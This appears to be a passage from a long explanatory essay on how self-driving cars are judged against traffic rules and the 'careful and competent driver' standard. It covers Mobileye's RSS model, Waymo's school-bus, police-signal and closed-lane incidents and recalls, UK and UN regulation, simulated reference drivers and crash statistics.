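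This duty begins only once the situation is dangerous and the other driver has failed to respond properly. A human driver might have noticed the other car wandering a minute earlier and dropped back. To decide whether it can escape, the automated car assumes that the other vehicle will carry on much as it is doing. The fifth rule also doesn't cover cases where every escape involves some collision. If the car could save a pedestrian only by scraping another vehicle, the rule would not require it to, though most people would probably want it to.

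### Use and criticism in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use RSS mainly to check what other software proposes. *Safe and Personalizable Logical Guidance for Trajectory Planning of Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that many systems add it as a final safety test because it is hard to build into the planning. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which a complex controller drives until the car is about to come closer than the safe distance, and then a simple controller takes over and makes the proper response. The complex controller can be a learned driving policy that nobody can interpret, because the safety proof depends only on the switch and the simple controller. The proof still covers only situations for which somebody has written a rule, and Hasuo warns that there are a great many situations to cover.

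*ScenePilot* (2026) calls RSS widely adopted but deliberately conservative. ScenePilot is meant to generate difficult test scenes that a car could still survive. The standard RSS distances would have classed too many of these as unsafe, so it uses shorter distances derived from what is physically possible. These suit testing, but a car that followed so closely in traffic would have no margin for error.

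*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the model to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. Any delay in the connection adds to the response time. In the worked example, another tenth of a second would add nearly 4 metres to the gap.

Mobileye plans to launch a robotaxi service in a large American city in 2027, according to IAA Mobility's *Mobileye Enters the Robotaxi Business, Plans to Launch Its Own Autonomous Fleet* (2026). Mobileye (2026) also announced that the German testing organisation TÜV SÜD had recommended its safety management system in March 2026 after a year-long review. The review covered processes and how safety responsibilities are organised, so it is not an endorsement of the formula.

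The company has also changed its position on statistics. In 2017 its researchers called it "naive at best" to try to guarantee safety by counting miles. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) describes the average time between failures as a key benchmark, though not a sufficient one. According to aeemobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, the company's newer approach requires a system to fail no more often than human drivers do and to take no unreasonable risks. The provider has to disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. Mobileye still says regulators should define reasonable risk, but until they do, the company that sells the system sets the numerical limits.

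## Waymo's failures with school buses, police signals and closed lanes

Some traffic rules leave no numbers for a regulator or a company to choose. In Texas, a driver approaching a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop sign swung out from the side must stop and stay stopped. The driver doesn't have to judge whether a child is about to cross. Yet from September 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia, while these signals were on.

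By November 2026 a Waymo had also driven off after a police officer stopped it, another had tried to get past a police roadblock, and about two dozen had entered closed lanes or construction zones on freeways. In each case the car went ahead when it should have waited, but the causes appear to have differed, and the public evidence doesn't establish the cause of some incidents.

### Making way for a stopped bus

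The federal inquiry began after a driverless Waymo in Atlanta turned left around a school bus and drove along its whole left side. The car passed the bus's crossing control arm, a bar that keeps children from walking close in front of the bus, near students who were getting off. It then passed the stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, or NHTSA (2025), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation that October. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought there had probably been other such incidents. It told Waymo in a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (NHTSA, 2025), that it would look for them and examine how well the company's cars follow school-bus laws.

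Waymo explained the failures when it recalled the software that month, in a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do, and it deployed this widely in mid-September. After that, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

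So two rules conflicted, and the car followed the wrong one. In the kind of rulebook Censi and colleagues proposed, staying stopped for a school bus would rank above making way for one. Waymo's fix has the same effect, since making way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. The feature for making way had existed before August without causing this behaviour. Someone who checked only the rules in September might have found nothing wrong, because the change was in the predictions the rules depended on.

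The cars had begun to obey a written rule, then broke it in a misplaced attempt to make way for the bus, as a courteous driver usually would. This does not fit the simple account that driverless cars master the written law but struggle with unwritten norms.

An explicit order of priority would have prevented the error, and Waymo added one. The cars also lacked an understanding that people have, since anyone who knows that a bus has stopped for children also knows that it isn't waiting for the car opposite to move. But the evidence for these early incidents points to a badly applied rule and a bad prediction, and does not show that a car has to understand what school buses are for in order to stop for them.

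In Waymo's first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. Waymo identified the fault in October and updated the fleet's software between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, which already had the update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and would not suspend service in school districts, although authorities in Texas had asked it to.

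### A wrong answer from Michigan

On 12 January 2026, shortly before eight in the morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The road is undivided, with two through lanes in each direction. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus had its red lights on and two stop arms out, and an empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

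According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed on the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, and there was no crash.

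The best-supported cause is the remote agent's error, because the agent gave the wrong answer and the Waymo moved off after receiving it. But the error had this effect only because of two features of the system. The software had stopped correctly but was not certain enough about the flashing lights and the two stop arms to stay stopped without asking, and Waymo's designers had allowed the car to proceed on one person's "No". The NTSB is still investigating and has not published what the agent could see or how long the agent had to look. If the picture was blurred or late, whoever designed the link shares some of the responsibility.

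The wrong "No" sent the car past a bus that was loading children, while a wrong "Yes" would only have delayed an empty car until the bus left. Waymo could require a second opinion before any car passes a possible school bus, or it could let agents confirm that a car should wait but not tell it to go. But a car that mistook a parked yellow lorry for a school bus might then sit in the road for a long time, which remote assistance exists partly to prevent.

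Unwritten norms explain this incident even less well than the earlier ones. The agent presumably knew what a school bus was and why drivers must stop for one, and Harry Collins would count such a person as a member of the society whose collective knowledge a machine lacks. But to answer the question, the agent had to look at a street in Texas and report correctly what was there, which did not require that kind of knowledge.

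### Counting violations by people and machines

Six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. The other five presumably had human drivers, and four of them passed illegally while the Waymo was stopped, as the law required.

The scene shows that human drivers break this rule too, but not how often, since investigators picked that morning because a Waymo had broken the law. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass illegally before deciding on the December recall, but the company's NHTSA filing omits the figures. A fair comparison would need the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus, for both Waymos and human drivers on the same streets. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymos have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, by the company's own figures. Crash rates don't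 measure illegal passing, though, because a car can pass a bus illegally many times without hitting anyone.

Even if the rates were equal, Waymo's violations would differ from the human ones because they share a cause. Any car with the August software could repeat the same fault until Waymo's engineers sent out a new version, whereas the five drivers in Austin each made a separate decision. A shared fault is also easier to fix, since no update can, within two weeks, stop thousands of human drivers from passing school buses.

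The violations continued after the remedy. According to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), the Austin school district knew of 20 incidents by early January. The NTSB mentions another on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to examine whether the remedy had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy.

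The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that 2,895 vehicles are under review. It lists 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The Austin figure is lower than the district's count from ten months earlier, so the two counts must cover different dates or use different definitions. Neither count separates violations before the update from those after it.

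A majority of incidents after the fix could mean either that the fix failed or that it worked as Waymo's engineers intended and other faults produced the same violation. The January incident supports the second explanation in its own case, because the car waited for an answer and left when it got the wrong one, and the filing on the remedy describes nothing that would have prevented this. The public evidence doesn't show what caused the others, and NHTSA has made finding their causes part of the query.

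Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is relevant evidence, particularly in Austin, where the bus on East Oltorf Street had cameras that record drivers who pass its stop arms. If the district's other buses have them too, few violations there would go unnoticed. The evidence is weaker elsewhere, because a car can break the law without being cited, and schools close for the summer. The reply also suggests that citations continued until about March, roughly four months after the company said the remedy was complete.

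### A child behind a parked car

NHTSA is also investigating a crash in which a Waymo struck a child on 23 January 2026, during school drop-off hours and within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The case involved no stop arm. According to NHTSA (2026), the child ran across the street towards the school from behind a double-parked SUV. Other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries.

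The written law helps much less here, because a speed limit only sets a maximum, and a careful driver who saw the crossing guard and the double-parked cars would probably go well below it. Mobileye's fourth rule, to take extra care wherever something blocks the view, applies directly, though someone would still have to decide how fast to assume a child might run out. If the car was already going slowly and braked as soon as the child appeared, even a very careful person might have hit the child. If it was passing the double-parked cars at the speed limit, the software failed to slow down when it should have. NHTSA's summary does not give the car's speed, so it supports neither conclusion.

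### The officer behind the traffic

A police officer's hand signals set temporary rules for a single junction. Waymo's cars can recognise such signals. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian account of the company's recall filing, says that on 8 May 2026 an officer signalled one of the cars to stop and it came to a complete halt at the stop line. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the junction looked clear. The car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

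AutoSpies, a site for car enthusiasts, has a mocking tone, but its main point matches Waymo's own statement. In The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo describes a car that followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer.

Failed perception is a poor explanation of this crash. The car had seen the officer and understood the signal well enough to stop, and a person in the same position could not have seen through the traffic either. The fault seems to lie in what happened to the instruction once its source was out of sight. In the notation of the traffic-law researchers, the car behaved as if it followed this rule:

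always (officer visible ∧ signalling stop ⇒ stay stopped)

The condition becomes false as soon as a lorry passes in front of the officer, and the duty to wait lapses with it. A better rule uses "until", another operator of temporal logic. "A until B" means that A holds in every snapshot before the one in which B becomes true:

always (officer signals stop ⇒ stay stopped until officer signals go)

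This is an inference from the car's behaviour, because Waymo has not described how its software stored the signal. The software may have used a learned estimate that faded, rather than a written condition. Still, the second rule is short, and a learner driver could follow it after hearing it once.

The second rule also fails if the officer drives away when the traffic lights come back on, because the car never gets the signal to go and waits until somebody intervenes. A person would look for other signs that the officer had finished, such as an empty traffic island or cars moving off on green. An engineer could list these as exceptions, but some of these signs can also appear when the officer is only hidden behind a lorry.

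A driver who knew what the officer was doing would have had a further reason to wait. Officers usually hold one stream of traffic to release another, so a junction that looks empty may be about to fill. On this reading, the car went because the junction was clear, even though the officer's signal meant that other traffic might be about to enter it. A person would plausibly have understood this, but the evidence doesn't show that a car must fail without that understanding, since the "until" rule would have kept it at the line.

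Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. It filed the recall, number 26E087, on 19 November. AutoSpies attributes part of the delay in publishing the recall to talks between NHTSA and Waymo about how robotaxis should respond to manual traffic control. If so, the two were still working this out after Waymo's cars had been dealing with manual traffic control for years.

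### When the traffic lights go out

When traffic lights fail, a police officer may direct traffic at a junction, but in a large power cut most junctions have no officer. California law requires drivers to treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign. In practice, this turns a big junction into a four-way stop, with the same kind of disputes about who arrived first that Nissan's researchers had filmed.

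IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock during power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, but it does not give the reason. The cars may not have recognised that the traffic lights were dead, or they may have applied the stop rule and then waited for a turn that nobody gave them. They may also have been waiting for remote staff who were busy with other cars. The first problem would require better perception, the second a change to the rules for taking turns, and the third more remote staff.

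A company could prevent most of the failures with buses and officers by making its cars wait whenever the right action is unclear, but the power cut shows the problem with this remedy. One waiting car inconveniences the drivers behind it, while a fleet that stops at the same moment can block a city, including its ambulances. Johannes Himmelreich's remark that small driving decisions become policy applies to decisions to wait as much as to decisions to proceed.

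### The traffic break on Interstate 280

A traffic break is a Californian police manoeuvre for slowing a whole freeway. One or more patrol cars join the road with their lights on and weave slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody can pass. This opens an empty stretch ahead, where crews can remove debris or deal with a crash.

On Friday 6 November 2026 the California Highway Patrol held back traffic on northbound Interstate 280 to clear debris. A Waymo reached the line of cars near John Daly Boulevard and began to look for a way round it. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved to close the gap, and the Waymo eventually returned to the line. Rivers adds that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder. The officers had no contact with Waymo before or afterwards,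 and Potter found no report of a citation.

The motoring journalist Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls meeting his first traffic break shortly after he moved to California. He had never heard of one and was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car because an officer swerving with flashing lights probably did not want to be overtaken. He argues from this that driving depends on social behaviour as well as rules.

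Of all these cases, his comparison best supports the view that the car failed to grasp what people were doing. Hogan got it right on his first attempt, without knowing a rule, by asking himself what a police officer could want. The Waymo's movements are consistent with software that treated the patrol cars as slow or stationary vehicles to go round.

But they are also consistent with other explanations. The software may not have identified the patrol cars as police, which would be a failure of perception, or it may have identified them but had no rule for a moving roadblock. The highway patrol's statement describes only what the car did and how officers stopped it, so it doesn't rule out any of these explanations. Hogan is also too generous to people when he claims that any other driver would have stayed behind, given how five drivers in Austin treated a school bus.

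The missing rule is harder to write than it looks. "Never pass a police car with its lights on" would leave a Waymo waiting behind every patrol car parked on the shoulder at a breakdown, where drivers are supposed to slow down and go by. The rule has to apply only to patrol cars that are blocking the lanes or moving across them. That condition is easy to add after seeing a traffic break, as Waymo's engineers now have. Hogan expects them to solve such problems one at a time, "recall by recall", much as people learn from experience. The company's record with closed lanes suggests that they will have to solve some problems more than once.

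### Gaps between the cones

A car should avoid hitting traffic cones, but the people who place them also use them to tell drivers that the space between them is closed. A car fits easily through the gaps in a row of cones on a freeway, so software that avoided every cone could still drive into the roadworks.

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. In Phoenix, one of its cars on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past signs closing the entry ramps and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Elliot Slade, who was in a Waymo with his fiancée that month, told CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*) that the car sped up among construction signs and lights with police in pursuit, and that he thought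 they would die. The car eventually left the freeway for a residential street.

Waymo took its cars off the freeways and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles. Its account, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), is that the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The report records that in Phoenix the cars did not recognise the signs closing the ramps, which is a failure of perception, or at least of reading a sign. For the Bay Area, it does not specify which cause applied or name the other hazards.

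If the fault lay in how the car ranked hazards, the case resembles the school buses. Suppose a stopped vehicle blocks a car's lane and the car detects empty road beyond the cones. A planner that scores a collision as very bad and a closed lane as slightly bad will drive between the cones. A person might do the same to avoid a crash, but would then stop or creep because there could be workers ahead. To fix the problem, Waymo improved its cars' recognition of construction zones, ranked the zones more appropriately against other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one.

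As part of the remedy, Waymo also improved how it identifies planned closures and keeps its cars out of them, though this taught the cars nothing about cones. David Autor called this approach simplifying the machine's surroundings. It works well for scheduled roadworks but cannot help with debris that has just fallen off a lorry.

Waymo began returning to the freeways on 25 June. Between 1 October and 6 November, its cars had eight more incidents involving closed lanes. On 6 November, the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing for recall 26E086, quoted in Wilkins (2026), *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three more Waymos entered freeway lanes that were coned off for construction. According to the filing, the cars were "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Waymo said in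 a statement reported by The Straits Times that the entries occurred in unusual circumstances and caused no collisions or injuries.

These eleven incidents are harder to attribute to a single missing rule than the May crash with the hidden officer. Waymo had a rule about construction zones by June and had raised its priority. The stated cause in November again includes recognition, which suggests that the cars often did not detect that a lane was closed. More training examples might reduce such failures. However, the November recall covers Waymo's sixth-generation system as well as the fifth, and the company had extended freeway service to Austin in September, so some of the incidents may have involved cars or roads that the June remedy was not designed for. Nobody has published how many closures Waymo's cars passed correctly in the same weeks.

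A car may have detected the cones without identifying what they were for, which would explain both why it drove between them and how fast it was going. But a car that had detected nothing unusual would have driven the same way. To distinguish the two, an investigator would need the car's internal record of what it had detected at that moment, which Waymo has not made public. Waymo's 2 July filing on the June recall attributes none of the April and May entries to remote staff.

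### Keeping the cars off the road

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited the traffic break on Interstate 280 and an incident in which three Waymos, probably the three from 9 November, entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. It said both happened despite an earlier restriction and after the corrections that followed the incidents in May.

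Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets too. This was the second such pause since the service began, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. The company filed both recalls on 19 November. Rivers reports that each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. Chen (2026), in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, connects the recalls with the ban. The cars already had the fix for hand signals, but Waymo had not finished one for closed lanes, and its interim remedy was to stay off the freeways.

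Waymo had dealt with floods in the same way. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on faster roads might detect a flooded lane that it possibly could not cross, and slow down without stopping. In such cases, the car perceived the flooding well enough to respond, but its response was too weak. IBTimes UK reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while its engineers looked for a lasting solution.

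Avoiding a danger that Waymo cannot yet handle is sensible, and it does not require the company to specify what a good driver would do. But avoidance works only when the place or time of the danger is known in advance, as with freeways or forecast heavy rain. School buses also run to a timetable, which is presumably why the Texas authorities thought Waymo could avoid them, but the buses stop on ordinary streets all over a city. Police officers can step into any junction without notice.

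The California ban will last until Waymo shows that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The department has described the result it wants and left the company to decide how to achieve it. Meanwhile, Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

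## Legal standards for machine drivers

Britain, like California's regulator, sets the result that a driverless car must achieve and leaves the company to work out how. Under UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), a vehicle passes the self-driving test if it can travel "safely and legally" with nobody controlling it or watching the road to intervene. The transport secretary decides whether a vehicle passes for the particular places and conditions in which it will drive itself. The Act contains no rules about gaps, cones or merging, and its standard of safety is the careful and competent human driver.

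### A standard borrowed from human drivers

British courts have long judged drivers against an imaginary standard driver. Under section 3ZA of the Road Traffic Act 1988, people drive without due care if their driving falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. The standard does not depend on the individual driver's ability. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner to the standard of an experienced driver. In *R v Bannister* (2009), it held that a police officer's advanced training was irrelevant to whether he had driven dangerously.

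Jurors can apply the standard without a definition because most of them drive, or have spent years in cars with people who do, and can draw on that unwritten knowledge. But jurors judge driving afterwards, so an engineer can't rely on them to decide what a car should do in traffic.

The "legally" half of the test requires a vehicle's risk of committing a traffic infraction to be acceptably low, so Parliament did not demand perfect obedience. To decide whether something is an infraction, officials ask whether a person at the controls would have committed an offence or incurred a penalty charge. They must assume that nobody can prove anything about the person's state of mind. Speeding still counts, since drivers are guilty of it whether or not they meant to speed. Careless driving also counts, because courts judge it from the driving itself. A company therefore could not satisfy even this half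 of the test just by coding the speed limits and the other exact rules.

The Act leaves the meaning of "safely" to a Statement of Safety Principles, which both Houses of Parliament must approve before the minister can authorise any vehicle. They have not yet done so. The government published a draft in June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), and the consultation on it has closed. In October, techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* reported that officials would analyse the responses and that a consultation on the rest of the framework would follow around the turn of the year. The government is aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road*. Companies that want to join Britain's pilot scheme before then must already show that their cars are at least as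 safe as a competent and careful driver.

### Ten principles

Several of the draft's ten principles describe what any driving examiner would look for, such as keeping control, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Others concern machines in particular, including the principle that vehicles should drive themselves only within the limits of their design.

The first principle is that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code. This principle does not separate the Code's legal requirements from its advice, so a machine may have to follow the advice more closely than most people do. The fifth principle is that vehicles should behave in ways other road users understand and signal their intentions clearly. The two principles can conflict, for example when British drivers would flash their headlights to let someone in.

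The seventh principle covers safe interaction with other road users, which includes "being considerate around" pedestrians, cyclists and others at particular risk. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne, lawyers whose firm answered the consultation, object that this wording is weaker than the careful and competent standard. The draft also narrows consideration by treating it as part of safety. A taxi that closed every gap in a queue could probably satisfy all ten principles, because it would inconvenience people in side roads without endangering them.

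Under the tenth principle, data from human drivers used for training or comparison should be sufficiently representative of drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired, pay attention and follow the rules. This sensibly addresses the worry that a network will learn to speed from people who speed, but it leaves developers to decide which recordings show bad judgement.

Some respondents had asked instead for a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers. The department replied that trials in Britain are too small to show whether a car meets such a target, that the country lacks good local benchmarks, and that collision figures arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

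A company would need to run its self-driving cars for roughly 600 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no more deadly than the average vehicle in Britain. About one person dies on British roads for every 200 million miles that vehicles travel. If a self-driving fleet had the same death rate, its chance of covering n million miles without a death would be e^(−n/200), which falls below 5% only when n reaches about 600. Waymo's whole American fleet was covering two million miles a week in autumn 2025, and at that pace it would take nearly six years to cover 600 million.

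The Department for Transport's companion paper, also entitled *Automated vehicles* (2026), summarises 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence. Some respondents objected that comparing the vehicles with human drivers would entrench an unambitious or poorly defined standard, and pointed out that people expect much more of railways and airlines. The department decided against a higher standard partly because nobody could say how to define or measure one. It also argued that the careful and competent driver is already better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

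In workshops for the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, people warmed to the "careful and competent" driver standard once they understood it, though they often found the phrase ambiguous. They explained it by describing how such a person drives, and rarely used statistics. The safety principles take the same approach. techUK, which represents technology companies, supports this approach but wants further guidance and asks regulators to apply the principles flexibly. Companies have an obvious interest in flexibility, but the request for guidance is reasonable, because developers learn very little about what to build from reading that a car should take "contextually appropriate action".

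### From one lane to the whole road

The standard of the competent and careful driver also appears in UN vehicle regulations, which Britain, the European Union, Japan and many others use to approve new models. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a human stays available to take over. It first applied only up to 60 km/h, but later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

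Because the task was so narrow, the regulation's drafters could write much of it as exact rules. At 60 km/h, for example, the car must stay at least 1.6 seconds behind the vehicle in front. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in metres a second. Time to collision is how long the two would take to meet if neither changed speed, counted from the moment the other vehicle's wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. The first term is half the time needed to lose the closing speed by braking at 6 m/s², because the gap shrinks at only half that speed on average while the car brakes. The second term allows for a delay. At a closing speed of 6 m/s, the threshold is 0.85 seconds, or a gap of about 5 metres. The duty applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at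 least 0.72 seconds beforehand. An inspector with a test track can check all of this.

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for systems that perform the whole driving task, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Because nobody could write a formula for every situation such a car might meet, the rules require a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Manufacturers must also have their safety management audited, use credible test methods, record safety data and keep monitoring their cars on the road, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The text quoted by the British government requires the system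 to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The government expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027.

An inspector can measure the 1.6 seconds under Regulation 157, but under the new rules she has to judge whether a manufacturer's argument is convincing, and inspectors in two countries may disagree. Officials were working on guidance to prevent this. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft, due for further refinement in September, that would explain the requirements and the evidence needed to meet them. Officials had therefore begun adding more detailed rules to the general standard before anyone applied it.

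The forum adopted the rules in two forms, a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a technical regulation that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked Americans to comment on the technical regulation. Countries that vote for a technical regulation must consider adopting it into their own law but may decline.

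### An imaginary driver with a stopwatch

One way to test whether a car drives as well as a careful and competent driver is to simulate that driver. Regulation 157 includes such a model as guidance, under which a car should be able to prevent any collision the modelled driver would have avoided.

When another vehicle cuts in, the model driver does not react until that vehicle has moved 0.375 metres sideways from the middle of its lane. She then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Her braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop on a dry road.

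Suppose she is travelling at 20 m/s and a car at 14 m/s starts to move into her lane. The gap at first shrinks by 6 metres every second. It shrinks by 6.9 metres before she begins to brake, 3.1 metres while the braking builds up, and 0.9 metres at full braking until the speeds match. She avoids a collision if the gap was more than about 11 metres when the sideways movement became noticeable. If it was 10 metres, she crashes, and under the regulation's guidance the crash would count as one that a careful and competent driver could not have prevented.

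A person might do better by slowing down earlier. She might see the other driver closing up behind a slow lorry, guess that he is about to pull out, and ease off before he moves. If she gained only half a second, she would need 3 metres less room. The amended regulation has a second model, from the European Commission's research centre, that rates how unsafe a situation is on a sliding scale and can begin to brake gently before the situation becomes critical. This is closer to how people drive, but the model still reacts to distances and speeds and doesn't take into account why the other driver might want to change lanes.

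Pierluigi Olleja, Gustav Markkula and Jonas Bärgman tested how competent and careful the two models are by comparing them with human drivers in real cut-ins, and found that they matched poorly. This matters because a machine that reacts too late can still meet the standard if the benchmark driver reacts equally late.

Waymo has its own imaginary driver, who is never impaired and always has her eyes on the conflict. Her response time depends on how long the evidence takes to overturn what she expected, so she reacts quickly to a car that swerves and slowly to one that drifts. In 2022 Waymo reported simulations based on fatal crashes in Arizona, in which either this driver or Waymo's software replaced the road user who had to respond to somebody else's mistake. The model driver prevented 62.5% of the crashes and the software 75%. This is a demanding comparison, because few human drivers could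 match someone who never looks away, but Waymo both designed the model and ran the simulations.

Researchers at Waymo and Delft University of Technology extended the idea with the Reference Driver, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. Julian Schumann and colleagues at the same institutions had described a model of this type in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025). Their simulated driver continually predicts how the scene will develop and picks the manoeuvre with the best expected outcome. It abandons its current plan only after enough evidence against that plan has built up. They tested the model in two emergencies, one where a vehicle ahead brakes and one where an oncoming vehicle crosses into the driver's lane. The model reproduced when people respond and how they choose between braking and swerving. The model in Regulation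 157 cannot reproduce that choice because its driver only brakes.

All these models mainly measure what happens in the last few seconds before a possible crash. Handling those seconds well is a large part of competence, since a tenth of a second can save a life. But a careful driver spends most of her time avoiding such situations. Because each simulation begins when the conflict does, it cannot test whether she would have slowed down outside a school, let someone out of a side road, or understood what a police officer wanted.

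Examiners can assess more of competent driving than written rules can capture. The Department for Transport reports that Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the framework used by driving examiners to assess automated cars, initially for the pilot scheme. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This defines the standard by reference to people who meet it.

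A road test is weaker evidence of competence for a machine than for a person. A British learner passes after about 40 minutes on the road if she makes no serious or dangerous faults and at most 15 minor ones. An examiner who has watched her deal with parked cars and roundabouts can reasonably assume that she knows what a fire engine is, but he cannot make similar assumptions about a machine. A Waymo could drive perfectly for 40 minutes and still have the fault that caused one to pass a stopped school bus.

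### What the crash figures can settle

If a test drive is too short to judge a machine driver, its crash record over millions of miles can provide more evidence. Streetsblog USA cites a 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body, which found that Waymo's taxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Counting only crashes that should be reported to the police makes the comparison fairer, because a robotaxi company has to report minor scrapes that two human drivers would settle between themselves.

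Waymo's own figures are even better. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human crash rates for the same cities and types of road. The British consultation cites their results, including 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where Levy and Murnane thought computers would struggle most. There were 96% fewer of these collisions with any reported injury.

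A separate study of insurance claims, by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, compared with about 78 and 26 expected for average drivers. One more injury claim would have changed the reduction in injury claims from 92% to 88%, so the exact percentage is not very reliable, but the general conclusion would still hold.

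This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver on the streets where the company has chosen to run them. It is weaker evidence that they match a careful and competent driver, because the human figures include drunk and distracted drivers. Both older studies used data from before the company began carrying passengers on freeways, and neither covers other manufacturers.

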